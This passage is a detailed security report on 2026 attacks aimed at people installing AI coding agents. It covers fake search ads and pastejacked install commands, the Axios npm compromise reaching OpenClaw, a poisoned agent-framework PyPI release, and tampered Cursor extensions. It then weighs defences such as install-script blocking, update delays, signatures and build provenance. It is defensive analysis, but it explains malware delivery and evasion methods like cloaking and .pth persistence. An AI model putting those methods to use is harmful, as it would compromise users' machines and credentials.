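Checking the domain inside the command is difficult too. ThreatRoundup's *Fake Claude Code and Homebrew Ads Hand Mac Developers a Malware Command* (2026) advises readers to check that it matches the vendor, and says the real instructions are on anthropic.com and brew.sh. But Anthropic's genuine command downloads from claude.ai, and Homebrew's downloads from a GitHub address, so a beginner who followed the advice strictly would reject both. Making an exception for GitHub addresses would be risky because attackers also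 host malware there.

Pastejacking defeats this check. In October 2026, Europa Press' *Ciberdelincuentes distribuyen instaladores falsos de Claude para Mac con 'Adception'* reported on a campaign that Push Security had discovered. The fake page displayed Anthropic's real install command, but its copy button put a malicious one on the clipboard. A user who checked the domain in the displayed command would have found it correct. *curl to sh* had not found a real attack of this kind on an installer.

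The Google ad in this campaign also misled users in a new way. It displayed the address bing.com because its link passed through Bing's system for counting clicks. The link then led through a hacked online shop in South America to the fake page. Push Security calls this technique "Adception".

Other commands mix genuine and malicious text. *When Trust Becomes the Payload in a Fake Codex ClickFix Campaign* (Osmani and Waizel, 2026) describes a command that begins with what looks like the normal npm instruction for installing Codex, then quietly downloads and runs the attackers' script.

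After studying a ClickFix campaign against Mac users, Microsoft (2026) recommends that organisations teach people that no legitimate download requires pasting a command into the terminal. This rule would stop nearly all of these attacks, but it is false because Anthropic, OpenClaw and Homebrew all tell users to paste a command. People installing Claude Code could follow the rule by choosing the desktop app, but only if they know it exists.

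Trend Micro suggests being especially suspicious of commands that contain unreadable strings. This is useful because the standard commands for Claude Code and OpenClaw contain a readable web address. It isn't sufficient, though. Walton found that attackers also register convincing domains for their commands.

ThaiCERT's advice to ignore sponsored results and type the official address is probably the most practical for a beginner, but the user still has to know the address, which was hard while OpenClaw's domain kept changing.

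### What the platforms have done

Google removes malicious ads when it learns of them. After 404 Media asked about an ad aimed at people looking for Claude plugins, Google said it had removed the ad and suspended the account. It also said it checks ads with its Gemini models and human reviewers and catches the vast majority of malicious ones before they run. Even if that is true, the few that get through can reach many people, as the 25,000 clicks on two claude.ai pages show.

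The advertiser may be a real business, which makes the problem harder for Google. Graphika's *Malicious Commands* describes scammers who used verified Google Ads accounts to appear credible. Verifying an advertiser's identity offers little protection if a criminal has taken over the account. ThreatRoundup summarises a November 2026 investigation by the security company Cato Networks, in which a nutrition company appeared as the advertiser for a Claude Code download. A fake Codex ad still contained scraps of text about health products. Cato Networks suspected that attackers had hijacked the accounts but couldn't prove it.

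Attackers who hijack an advertiser's account can also spend its ad budget. Push Security notes that large companies often spend more than $20,000 a month on Google Ads and may take a while to notice a discrepancy. Google told AdExchanger that it secures hijacked accounts, returns them to their owners and issues credits where necessary, but this doesn't help anyone who clicked the ad and ran the command.

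Attackers also hide their pages from anyone who might report them, so an ad reviewer could open a link and find nothing wrong. Microsoft confirmed more than 250 domains in the Mac campaign, many of which checked each visitor's browser, screen and graphics hardware before showing anything. People on real Macs saw a fake download page with a "Verified Publisher" badge, while automated scanners saw a blank page or a harmless decoy. Osmani and Waizel saw harmless content when they opened a fake Codex page on a device that wasn't a Mac, and the "Adception" page showed an error to anyone who hadn't arrived from Google or Bing.

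GitHub removed the fake OpenClaw repositories within eight hours of Huntress's report, but a near-identical one appeared under another account a day later. Huntress doesn't mention any response from Microsoft about Bing's recommendation. GitHub also deleted about 500 repositories from an early wave of the game-cheat campaign, and GitHub and Hugging Face were investigating the rest at the start of December.

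Anthropic banned the accounts behind the shared chats that Trend Micro reported, disabled the chats and said it was adding further protections against abuse. In July, however, *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that attackers had again used artifacts. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide can be used to empty crypto wallets* (2026) described a fake Claude Code guide at a genuine claude.ai sharing address, promoted through a Google ad. Some of these pages may have gone up before Anthropic's new protections took effect.

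Trend Micro wants Anthropic to look for shared chats that contain terminal commands and receive visitors from paid ads. This test seems promising because few people would pay to advertise an ordinary conversation. AdGuard argues that Anthropic shouldn't host users' pages on its main domain. A separate domain would stop strangers' pages from appearing under the claude.ai name, but it would have to look unrelated to the company. Attackers used Evernote's shared notes even though Evernote kept them on a subdomain, share.evernote.com.

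The October and November reports show that search ads for fake AI agents were still running in late 2026. Nobody seems to have published a count of infected computers across these campaigns, so it is hard to tell whether the platforms' efforts have reduced the number of victims or mainly made attackers change accounts and addresses more often.

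## How does malicious code get into the genuine software?

A user can find the right page, run the genuine command and still install malware if an attacker has altered the software earlier in the supply chain. Three attacks in 2026 worked this way. In March, an attacker took over a maintainer's account and published malicious versions of Axios, one of OpenClaw's indirect dependencies. In October, an attacker replaced copies of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. In November, somebody published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, containing code that ran whenever Python started.

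### Axios: a stolen account

*Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) reports that Axios is downloaded more than 100 million times a week and that 174,000 npm packages depend on it. A malicious version can therefore reach many people who have never heard of Axios.

The attacker first deceived Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of Axios, according to his post-mortem, which Solar Designer (2026) quoted in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*. About two weeks before the bad release, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited Saayman to a Slack workspace with the company's branding and fake staff profiles. During a Microsoft Teams video meeting that followed, Saayman got a prompt about an out-of-date component. He assumed it was related to Teams and installed the update, which was a remote-control program. Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim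 posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* attributes the campaign to UNC1069, a North Korean group.

ClickFix pages use the same pretext. Here it fooled Saayman, the maintainer of one of npm's most popular packages, so telling beginners to be careful is unlikely to protect them. He had also switched on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. That didn't stop the attacker, who already controlled his computer.

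The attacker first prepared plain-crypto-js, a copy of the harmless crypto-js package with an install script added. At 00:21 UTC on 31 March, the attacker published Axios 1.14.1. Its source code was identical to the previous version's, and the only meaningful change was a line that listed plain-crypto-js as a dependency. Nothing in Axios used that package, but npm downloaded it along with Axios and ran its install script, which fetched a remote-control program for Windows, Mac or Linux.

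The script then deleted itself and replaced the package's description file with a clean copy, so a user who inspected the folder afterwards would have found no sign of an install script.

Bugs weakened the malware on two of the three systems. On Linux, it crashed in many automated environments. On Windows, it set itself to run at every login but never started its main function. However, it downloaded a fresh copy each time, so the attacker could have fixed the bug later.

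At about 01:00, the attacker published a second bad version, 0.30.4, for projects that still used the older series. Outsiders noticed the problem at around the same time and reported it on GitHub, but the attacker also controlled Saayman's GitHub account and deleted the reports. Saayman's account had higher permissions than another maintainer's, so that maintainer couldn't lock the attacker out and had to contact npm directly. npm removed both versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first one appeared.

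According to the timeline in ThreatBook's *OpenClaw Users at Risk*, an automated scanner run by the security company Socket flagged plain-crypto-js at 00:05, about six minutes after its publication and a quarter of an hour before the attack on Axios users began with the release of Axios 1.14.1. However, npm kept serving plain-crypto-js until 03:29.

OpenClaw users were at risk because of the way npm chooses versions. ChainCatcher's *Slow Fog* reports that the security company SlowMist found that OpenClaw 2026.3.28 had a dependency requiring Axios `^1.7.4`, which means version 1.7.4 or any later one below 2.0.0. Someone who ran `npm install -g openclaw@2026.3.28` during those three hours could therefore have received Axios 1.14.1. People who built OpenClaw from its source code were safe because the developers' lock file specified Axios 1.13.5 and 1.13.6, but the easier npm installation didn't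 use that file.

ThreatBook, which sells security software, saw the malicious code run during OpenClaw installations on both Windows and Mac computers. The attack therefore reached some OpenClaw users, but nobody knows how many because ThreatBook gives no number.

Other people's versions of OpenClaw also carried the malware. Sonatype's *Axios Compromise on npm Introduces Hidden Malicious Package* reports the same component in other OpenClaw-related packages, and JFrog's *Cross-Platform Threat* lists four affected versions of @shadanai/openclaw and one of @qqbrowser/openclaw-qbot. A beginner who searched npm for OpenClaw could have mistaken either package for the official one.

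### agent-framework: code that runs when Python starts

Microsoft's agent-framework is a set of Python components for building AI agents. The people who use it directly are mostly programmers, but anyone who installs an agent built with it may also get it as a dependency. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) reports that attackers published versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 on PyPI on 17 November, 33 minutes apart.

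These versions didn't need an install script. Each one placed a small `.pth` file in the folder where Python keeps installed packages. Python reads these files every time it starts and runs any import lines in them, so the malicious code ran whenever the user started any program that used that copy of Python, even one unrelated to agent-framework. Pip, the standard Python package manager, is a Python program too, so a user who tried to uninstall the package with pip could have run the malware again.

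The code collected passwords and keys from settings and files, especially those for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. On computers running in Azure, it also requested new access tokens. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that it also targeted tokens for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically. These targets suggest that the attackers wanted access to companies more than to home users, though the code would also have taken the keys that many people keep in plain text files for their agents.

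By the next day, PyPI had quarantined both versions. It was still unclear how the attackers had obtained permission to publish.

### Cursor: altered files in a marketplace

Cursor users can add extensions to the editor, including Anthropic's extension for Claude Code. Cursor's extension marketplace gets its extensions from Open VSX, a public registry, and serves them from a cache, a store of copies that speeds up downloads.

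Early reports blamed a hijacked Anthropic account for the malicious extension that appeared in Cursor's marketplace on 29 October. The next day, Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) compared those first claims with registry records. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November after a two-week investigation, gives a different cause, which replaces the one in the early reports.

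The breach began when Fireworks, an outside company that Cursor used to train and run AI models, exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, and found a small number of working credentials in them. These gave the attacker access to some of Cursor's internal tools, which contained more credentials. One of the stolen credentials let the attacker write to the marketplace's cache.

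The attacker then placed altered copies of the Claude Code extension directly in the cache, under Anthropic's name and the genuine extension's identifier, so users who installed it from inside Cursor had no visible reason for suspicion. Open VSX never held the malware. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports Microsoft's statement that its own marketplace and the Claude Code package on npm were unaffected, and that Anthropic had confirmed its systems were not compromised.

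The altered copies were available for about 11 hours, and Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users received one. The extension added the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for logging in to the computer over SSH, a system for remote access. It then tried to turn on remote login and open a connection to the attacker's server, and it installed a background script that retried about once a minute. Turning on remote login requires administrator rights, which the extension usually lacked, so this step failed on most computers. The extension could still send the attacker the names of the computer and its user, and other system details.

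Coding agents helped make this attack possible. People give them keys and passwords during ordinary work, and some of these remained in the session records that Cursor shared with Fireworks. Cursor says less than 0.01% of its customers had credentials exposed, but the attack needed only a few credentials to succeed.

### Cleaning up after a bad update

Uninstalling the altered extension did not repair the computer, because the background scripts ran independently of the extension. Cursor's *Security notice* asked users to begin with a check in the terminal. Mac users pasted a command that searched the list of login keys for the attacker's label, "svc-telemetry", and Windows users pasted a longer command into PowerShell.

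Anyone who found the key had to download a removal script and run it from the terminal. On Windows, this meant opening PowerShell as an administrator and running a command that bypasses the system's restrictions on scripts. Users also had to switch to a different computer that they trusted, replace every password and key that someone could have reached from the affected one, and end their login sessions. Cursor also asked them to consider rebuilding the affected machine.

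This advice is reasonable for a company with security staff, but non-experts would find it hard to follow. It also closely resembles what the fake pages in ClickFix attacks ask people to do, so anyone who had learned to distrust pages that offer a terminal command as a fix would have had good reason to hesitate. If Cursor had run a removal tool from inside the editor, users would not have needed the terminal, though they would still have had to change their passwords. A person with only one computer could make many of those changes on a phone.

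The first notice also named only version 2.1.313. A later edition, which survives in Japanese as Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, added version 2.1.312. Someone who read the first notice and found 2.1.312 on their computer could have wrongly concluded they were safe. The search for the attacker's key would have worked for either version.

Cursor handled one part of the recovery well for non-experts. It knew who its users were, so it could warn the affected ones through the editor and by email. Nobody keeps a list of OpenClaw users, so users who had received the bad version of Axios got no similar message. CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* (2026) advised organisations that used the affected versions to check their systems. A person with OpenClaw on a laptop would have had to realise that a warning about a JavaScript component applied to them.

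The Axios malware was also harder to find afterwards because the install script had removed its own traces. SlowMist and ThreatBook advise users to look for a folder called plain-crypto-js and treat it as a sign of infection, even if its contents look clean. In the agent-framework case, The Hacker News quotes the security company SafeDep as warning that replacing stored passwords is not enough, because the malware could also obtain newly issued tokens.

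### What the registries changed

Registries and package managers introduced several defences in 2026, most of them after the Axios attack. None would have stopped all three attacks.

| Defence | Axios | agent-framework | Cursor extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm 12 blocks install scripts | Stops the attack as carried out | No effect, since the code ran when Python started | No effect, since the code was in the extension itself |
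| PyPI closes older releases to new files | No effect on npm | No effect, since both versions were new | No effect, since the attacker bypassed the registry |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Did not stop it, though Axios used them | Unknown, since the way in is unknown | No effect, since the attacker published nothing |
| Waiting period of at least a day | Stops it | Probably stops it | Depends on the age of the altered versions |

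**Install scripts.** GitHub, which runs npm, released npm 12 on 8 July 2026. This version no longer runs install scripts from dependencies unless the user has approved them (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). It also refuses dependencies that come from a Git repository or an ordinary web address instead of the registry, unless the user allows them.

According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), npm v12 also blocks a build step that npm used to start automatically when a package contained a file called `binding.gyp`. *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) describes attacks that had already used this step to run code from packages with no declared install script, which got them past scanners that looked only for declared scripts.

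In the Axios attack, npm 12 would have downloaded plain-crypto-js but skipped its install script. Nothing in Axios used the component, so the malware would not have run. The installation would have finished normally, with a warning about the skipped script.

However, the attacker could easily have got around the block by adding one line to Axios that loaded plain-crypto-js. The malicious code would then have run as soon as a program started using Axios. The block is valuable to a programmer who downloads a component and inspects it before running anything. But a beginner usually starts an agent immediately, and OpenClaw's installer opens the setup program by itself, so the block might delay the attacker by only a few seconds.

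The block covers global installs, which make a program available everywhere on the computer and are the usual way to install an agent from npm. A global install has no project file to record approvals in, so users should name the approved packages in the install command or in their personal settings, according to npm's documentation. The ordinary approval command, `npm approve-scripts`, produces an error for global installs.

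OpenClaw's installer makes this decision for beginners. But it approves OpenClaw's own install script, so someone who stole OpenClaw's publishing credentials could still run code during installation.

Many users may not have npm 12, because npm normally comes with Node.js. ApostropheCMS, which makes website-building software, told its users that Node.js releases up to version 26 came with an npm that warned about install scripts but still ran them. Gooding reported in July that npm's developers hoped to bring version 12 to Node.js 24 and 26, but the Node.js release team would decide. Beginners rarely choose their npm version, so this decision affects them more than the new rule does.

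Approval can also become a habit. Some genuine packages need an install script to build part of themselves, and if npm skips it, the program may crash later. npm can list the scripts awaiting approval and the command each would run, but Gooding points out that the list doesn't show what the commands do, such as whether they read passwords or contact a server. A non-expert whose agent has just crashed will probably approve everything on the list.

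npm 12 also removed one useful protection. By May 2026, OpenClaw's packages on npm included a special lock file, which OpenClaw's *npm shrinkwrap* describes as a receipt for the exact component versions that npm should install. With this file, a user who installed OpenClaw during another attack like the one on Axios would have received the versions that the developers had reviewed. npm 12 stopped supporting such files, and OpenClaw's *Dependency locking* confirms that the main package no longer includes one. Most of OpenClaw's plugins avoid the problem by carrying their dependencies with them.

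In July 2026, PyPI began rejecting new files for any release more than 14 days old, according to *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026). Before that, someone with a stolen credential could add a malicious file to a version that people had trusted for months. The rule causes little inconvenience, since PyPI found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had recently added a file for a new Python version that late.

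PyPI's upload rule did not apply to the agent-framework attackers because they published new version numbers. The Cursor attacker changed what users received under an existing name and version number, which is closer to what PyPI wanted to prevent. But that attacker made the change in a cache, and a rule about registry uploads cannot stop someone from changing copies later in the distribution chain. A signature check on the user's computer could detect such a change.

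Python also has no direct equivalent of npm's new block that would stop the `.pth` method. Trent recommends a pip setting that accepts only ready-made packages, which avoids running build code during installation. But the malicious versions of agent-framework were ready-made packages, so this setting would have allowed them.

**Publishing credentials.** Maintainers have often kept long-lived tokens that let their build systems publish new versions. Anyone who steals such a token can publish malicious versions until somebody cancels it. With trusted publishing, a maintainer links a package to one automated build process. When that process runs, the registry verifies its identity and issues a short-lived credential, so there is no permanent token to steal.

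Axios already used trusted publishing for its main series, including version 1.14.0, but the older 0.x series still relied on a long-lived token. Tafani-Dereeper found that the attacker bypassed trusted publishing by releasing 1.14.1 from Saayman's account. npm accepted the release, although its own records showed that the publishing method and the maintainer's email address had both changed since the previous version. A safer publishing method gives limited protection while the registry still accepts the old ones.

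GitHub is gradually restricting one of these alternatives, npm tokens that let automated systems skip two-factor authentication. Under GitHub's plan, these tokens lose the ability to change account settings in August 2026 and to publish directly around January 2027. After that, they will only be able to submit new versions for approval. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* describes how each new version waits in a queue until a maintainer releases it.

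This might not have stopped the Axios attack, because the attacker controlled Saayman's computer and account and might have been able to approve the release too. Requiring confirmation on a separate device would have made approving it harder.

In October, researchers disclosed a flaw in trusted publishing itself, according to *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8* (Rojas, 2026). npm identified a build process by its code repository's name without checking the repository's permanent ID, so a stranger could register a name that a project had abandoned and publish new versions of its package. More than 1,500 packages were vulnerable. GitHub now cancels links that it hasn't validated within 48 hours.

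Expiring credentials might have helped more in the Cursor case, although the registries' rules don't cover that case. Most of the session records were from 2025, and some of the credentials in them still worked when the attacker found them. Credentials that lasted only a few hours would have been useless by then.

### How long should an update wait?

A waiting period would have stopped more of these attacks than the other defences. It works because researchers usually discover a malicious release quickly. By default, pnpm, an alternative to npm, does not install a release until it is 24 hours old. Since 14 July 2026, Dependabot, a GitHub service that proposes updates to programmers, has waited three days before proposing a new release. Pip and npm offer similar settings, but the user has to turn them on.

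Waiting 24 hours before installing a new version would have avoided both malicious versions of Axios, which npm removed within three hours, and probably agent-framework as well. In the Cursor case, the protection depends on which versions the attacker altered, because the wait normally counts from the day a version first came out. If the altered versions were new, a user who waited would still have been on an older, clean one. But the attacker could have altered an older version in the cache, in which case waiting would not have helped.

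Delaying updates also leaves flaws unfixed for longer. Suppose a program gets ten security fixes a year and, without a delay, a user's computer would install each one on the day it appears. The table compares four settings.

| Delay | Bad release withdrawn after 11 hours | Bad release withdrawn after 5 days | Extra time with known flaws, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Installed | Installed | 0 days |
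| 24 hours | Avoided | Installed | Up to 10 days |
| 3 days | Avoided | Installed | Up to 30 days |
| 7 days | Avoided | Avoided | Up to 70 days |

A seven-day delay avoids the 11-hour release with 157 hours to spare, while a 24-hour delay avoids it with 13. The longer delay is safer if researchers take several days to notice a bad release, but it adds up to 60 days a year in which attackers can use flaws that the maker has already repaired and often described in public. (The total is lower if some of the delays overlap.)

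A simple formula shows when a delay is worthwhile. Let *b* be the number of bad releases a year that the user would otherwise install, *f* the number of security fixes, *d* the delay in days, and *h* the chance per day that an attacker uses a known, unrepaired flaw against this user. If both kinds of attack do equal harm, and the delay is long enough to avoid the bad releases, it helps when:

*b* > *f* × *d* × *h*

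With one bad release every two years, *b* is 0.5. Delaying ten fixes by seven days each adds 70 days of exposure, so the delay helps only if *h* is below 0.5 ÷ 70, or about 0.7% a day. For a 24-hour delay, the limit is 5% a day. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured *b* or *h* for people who run agents at home. Still, by this calculation a short delay is better than a long one, because the first day provides most of the benefit against attacks like those of 2026.

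The right delay also depends on the flaw being fixed. Waiting a week to fix the early OpenClaw flaw, in which one click could give an attacker control of the agent, would have been a poor choice, but a fix for a minor flaw in a rarely used component could safely wait much longer. Dependabot therefore proposes security updates immediately and delays only the others. npm's release notes for version 12 describe a warning that appears when a waiting period blocks a security fix, and a way to exclude chosen packages from the wait. Both rely on the user to read the warning and know what to do. Someone other than the publisher also has to confirm that any exempted release is a genuine fix, because otherwise an attacker who had stolen the publisher's account could label a malicious version urgent.

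Waiting to install new versions relies partly on other people installing them first and suffering the consequences. But automated scanners can also catch malicious code, and in the Axios case one flagged the malicious component within minutes, without needing a victim to report it. A more serious weakness is that attackers can outlast the delay, as Trent concedes, for example with code that does nothing harmful for its first two weeks.

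Turning off automatic updates would be worse for most beginners. They would avoid some bad releases but could easily forget to update for months, leaving them without fixes. An automatic update that waits a day, with exceptions for urgent fixes, would suit them better, provided the software maker or package manager sets it up. pnpm already waits by default, but OpenClaw's one-line installer overrides npm's waiting period.

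## What do checksums, signatures and build records prove?

A waiting period works only if somebody finds the bad release in time. Checksums, signatures and build records let a computer check a file before running it, even if nobody has reported a problem. They are evidence of where the file came from and whether anyone has changed it, but not of whether the program is safe.

### From a checksum to a signed list

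Claude Code's installer uses a checksum function called SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 64-character value. Nobody has published a practical way to make a different file with the same value.

A checksum comparison is only as reliable as the source of the expected value. *Claude Code Setup* (Nakagami, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's install script as of May 2026. The script got the latest version number from the download server, then fetched a manifest, a file that lists the program's expected checksum for each type of computer. It downloaded the program, computed its checksum and compared the result with the value in the manifest. If they differed, it deleted the program and stopped.

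Comparing the program's checksum with the one in the manifest catches a corrupted download or a wrong file sent by mistake. But as Nakagami points out, the manifest comes from the same server as the program, so an attacker who controls that server can replace both, and the checksums will still match.

A publisher can reduce this problem by keeping the checksum on a different server from the program. Anthropic's script came from claude.ai, while the program and the manifest listing its checksum came from downloads.claude.ai. If the script had contained the checksum, an intruder who controlled only the download server could not have passed off an altered program, but Anthropic would have had to change the script for every release.

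In *Why doesn't your script verify sha?*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user posted the early 2026 installer script for Cursor's command-line agent. The script already named one exact version of the program but unpacked it without verifying a checksum. The user pointed out that the script and the program came from different domains, a situation in which a checksum inside the script would help. Cursor may have changed the installer since.

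A digital signature removes the need to trust the server. The publisher creates a pair of keys, keeps the secret key and shares the public key. Signing software uses the secret key and a file to produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check against the file. Only someone with the secret key can make a new signature that passes this check.

One signature can cover many files if the publisher signs a list of their checksums. Let *pk* be the publisher's public key, *M* the manifest, *s* its signature, *P* the downloaded program, *H* the checksum function, and *M*[*x*] the manifest's entry for the user's type of computer. The program is the one the publisher approved if both of these hold:

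- Verify(*pk*, *M*, *s*) = true
- *H*(*P*) = *M*[*x*]

The user needs both tests. The checksum test alone will pass if an intruder has written a new list to match a malicious program, and the signature test alone will pass if the intruder has swapped only the program and left the genuine list and signature in place.

Both tests also assume that the underlying mathematics is sound. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect software signing.

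### Checking Claude Code by hand

Anthropic's *Advanced setup* gives a procedure for carrying out both tests with gpg, a free program for handling keys and signatures.

| Step | Main command | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Import Anthropic's public key | `gpg --import` | gpg reports the new key |
| Compare the key's fingerprint | `gpg --fingerprint security@anthropic.com` | The same 40 characters as on the setup page |
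| Verify the manifest | `gpg --verify manifest.json.sig manifest.json` | "Good signature", with Anthropic's name |
| Compare the program's checksum | `shasum -a 256 claude` on a Mac, `sha256sum claude` on Linux | The same 64 characters as in the manifest |

A fingerprint is a short value computed from a key and is easier to compare than the key itself. The user also has to download the manifest and its signature for the right version.

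Even when the manifest is genuine, gpg prints a warning that the key "is not certified with a trusted signature". Anthropic says this is normal for a newly imported key. gpg cannot tell who owns the key, so the user is meant to check that by comparing fingerprints. A beginner who does everything correctly still gets a warning in capital letters and has to know that it is harmless.

Manifest signatures begin with version 2.1.89. Earlier versions have only the list of checksums, so this procedure can't protect people who install them if an intruder has broken into the download server.

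Mac and Windows users can do a shorter check, because Anthropic also signs each program for those systems. They can test that signature with one command, `codesign` on a Mac or `Get-AuthenticodeSignature` in PowerShell on Windows. The Linux programs are not signed individually, so a Linux user who chose the one-line installer needs to check the signed manifest. On Windows, the gpg steps require Git Bash or WSL (a Linux system that runs inside Windows).

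The manual check is weaker when done after installation. The May script ran the program as soon as the checksum matched, so someone who then checks the installed copy is testing a program that has already run, and malware could have replaced gpg by then. It is safer to download the program separately and verify it before running it. A manual check also covers only one version, and Claude Code updates itself in the background.

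Anthropic could put the signature test in the installer script, which already fetches the manifest and stops if the checksum is wrong. The script would need the public key and a tool for verifying signatures, which many computers lack. The test would protect users from an intruder on the download server without any effort on their part, but not from an intruder on claude.ai, who could delete the test from the script.

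### Getting the right key

A signature shows only that a file matches a key. If an attacker gets the user to import the attacker's own key, malicious files signed with that key will pass verification.

Anthropic distributes its key from the same server as its programs and publishes the key's fingerprint on its documentation site, code.claude.com. An intruder who controls only the download server can replace the key, but the new key's fingerprint won't match the published one. Comparing the fingerprints is the only step that catches a false key, and it is easy to skip because the later steps will appear to work without it. It won't catch an intruder who also controls the documentation site and can change the published fingerprint.

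A user can gain more confidence by getting the fingerprint from somewhere the attacker is unlikely to control, such as a colleague's computer or a copy of the documentation saved months earlier. Keeping the genuine key after importing it also helps, because an attacker who later breaks into both sites can't change the copy on the user's computer.

The Linux package managers apt and dnf handle this step differently. With apt, the user has to run a separate command to display the fingerprint, and can skip it. dnf pauses the first installation and asks the user to confirm the fingerprint, which makes the step harder to miss, though the user can still approve it without comparing anything.

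### Signatures that the operating system checks

Apple and Microsoft supply the starting keys with the computer, so users don't have to compare fingerprints. On Windows, these keys include the root certificates of organisations called certificate authorities. A certificate authority confirms a developer's identity and issues a code-signing certificate that links the developer's name to its public key. Windows can then use that certificate to check the program's signature, and use a root certificate already on the computer to check the developer's certificate.

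This system is meant to detect changes made to a program after the developer has signed it, and to make it harder to distribute malware anonymously. Windows users can still run unsigned programs, but they may have to get past a warning.

Apple issues developers' certificates itself and also scans apps for malware, a step called notarization. When a user first opens a downloaded app, Gatekeeper checks that it has been notarized. Someone who steals a developer's certificate can sign malware with it, but if Apple refuses to notarize anything more under that certificate, macOS blocks the new app by default, though the user can override the block. If Apple revokes the certificate, macOS also blocks new downloads and first launches of older apps signed with it.

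A computer also can't confirm a genuine signature if it lacks the root certificate that the signature depends on. In spring 2026, Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, mistook genuine root certificates from the certificate authority DigiCert for malware and removed them from some computers. Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, told DigiCert's customers that an update should restore the certificates automatically.

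### Old versions with good signatures

Signed Linux repositories work the same way as Anthropic's manifest. With apt, the repository's owner signs an index that contains checksums of the package lists, and those lists contain checksums of the packages. The signature therefore also protects packages downloaded from mirrors that hold copies.

But an ordinary signature stays valid even after a newer version is released. Suppose an intruder controls Anthropic's download server but doesn't have the signing key. The May install script read the latest version number from a small unsigned file, so the intruder could carry out a rollback attack by replacing that number with an old version's, choosing one with a known flaw. The old manifest still has a valid signature, and the old program still matches it, so both checks pass. In a freeze attack, the intruder keeps listing the current version as the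 latest after an update is released, so users don't receive the next security fix.

An apt repository's owner can put an expiry date in the signed index, and apt refuses to use the index after that date. The Update Framework, a public design for update systems, goes further by dividing the signing among four roles with separate keys.

| Role | What its key signs | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
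| Root | The list of valid keys for all the roles | Lasting damage from a stolen key, because the owners can replace it |
| Targets | The checksums and sizes of the programs | Altered programs |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current lists | Combinations of old and new lists |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of the newest snapshot | Freeze attacks |

All four kinds of signed file have expiry dates, and the updater rejects any file with a lower version number than the one it already has. The owners can keep the root keys on devices that never connect to the internet and require several people to sign each change. The timestamp key has to be online because it signs so often, but someone who steals only that key can at most delay updates and can't approve a malicious program.

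This suits non-experts well because the updater does all the checking. The publisher has to manage the keys and renew the signed files, and a publisher who forgets to renew them can block everyone's updates. The first installation still depends on getting a genuine updater that contains the right root keys.

### Records of how a file was built

A long-lived signing key is valuable to a thief, and its owner may not notice that someone else is using it. Sigstore, a free signing service, addresses both problems. The signer first proves an identity, which can be a person's email account or an automated build process. Sigstore then issues a certificate valid for only a few minutes, and the signer uses a temporary key once and discards it.

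Sigstore also records the signature in a public log designed to let outsiders detect any attempt to alter or remove an entry. If maintainers find a signature they didn't make, they know somebody has misused their identity. But the log doesn't block anything, and it helps only if somebody monitors it.

npm uses Sigstore to sign provenance records, which state which source code and build system produced a package. A standard called SLSA sets levels for how far users can rely on such records. At Level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs the record. This stops an attacker from passing off an impostor package as the product of a repository that the attacker doesn't control. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build can't tamper with another or reach the signing credentials. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), npm's built-in records meet Level 2.

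Checking provenance records can catch some malicious releases but not others, as two attacks in 2026 showed. In one, the malicious versions of Axios had no provenance record, although genuine releases normally did (AutoDoc Security Notes, *Last week I told you to check provenance*). A package manager that required a record for Axios would have refused to install them.

On 11 May, attackers got past that defence at TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript components. They proposed a code change from their own copy of a TanStack repository, and a badly configured automated test ran their code with the project's own privileges. The code left malicious files in a cache, and TanStack's genuine release process later loaded them. The malicious code then took the temporary publishing credential from the computer's memory and used it to publish to npm.

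The attackers released 84 malicious versions across 42 packages. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* notes that each package received two, a few minutes apart. Every version had a valid provenance record that named the correct repository and release process. The records were accurate because the malware had come out of TanStack's build system.

The SLSA project argues that a Level 3 build system would have prevented the attack by keeping the malicious files out of the cache. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but the argument is convincing because Level 3 explicitly forbids this kind of interference. The project also concedes that the standard doesn't cover the badly configured test and that a Level 3 record doesn't show that the source code is harmless.

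Both release runs failed, yet packages appeared on npm while they were running. An alert for that combination could have exposed the attack within minutes. Another check is for an independent group to build the program from the same source on its own computers and compare the results. If the two files differ, something may have interfered with one of the builds. This check works only if a clean build produces exactly the same file every time, which many projects haven't achieved.

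### Five attackers

The table assumes that the user already has the genuine public key and that the installer refuses to continue when a check fails.

| Attacker | Checksum from the same server | Publisher's signature | Level 2 build record |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the network | Adds little to HTTPS | Stops altered files | Stops altered files |
| Controls the download server | No protection | Stops altered files, but not old signed versions | Stops altered files, but not old versions |
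| Has stolen publishing credentials | No protection | Works if the signing key is kept elsewhere | Stops releases made outside the usual build |
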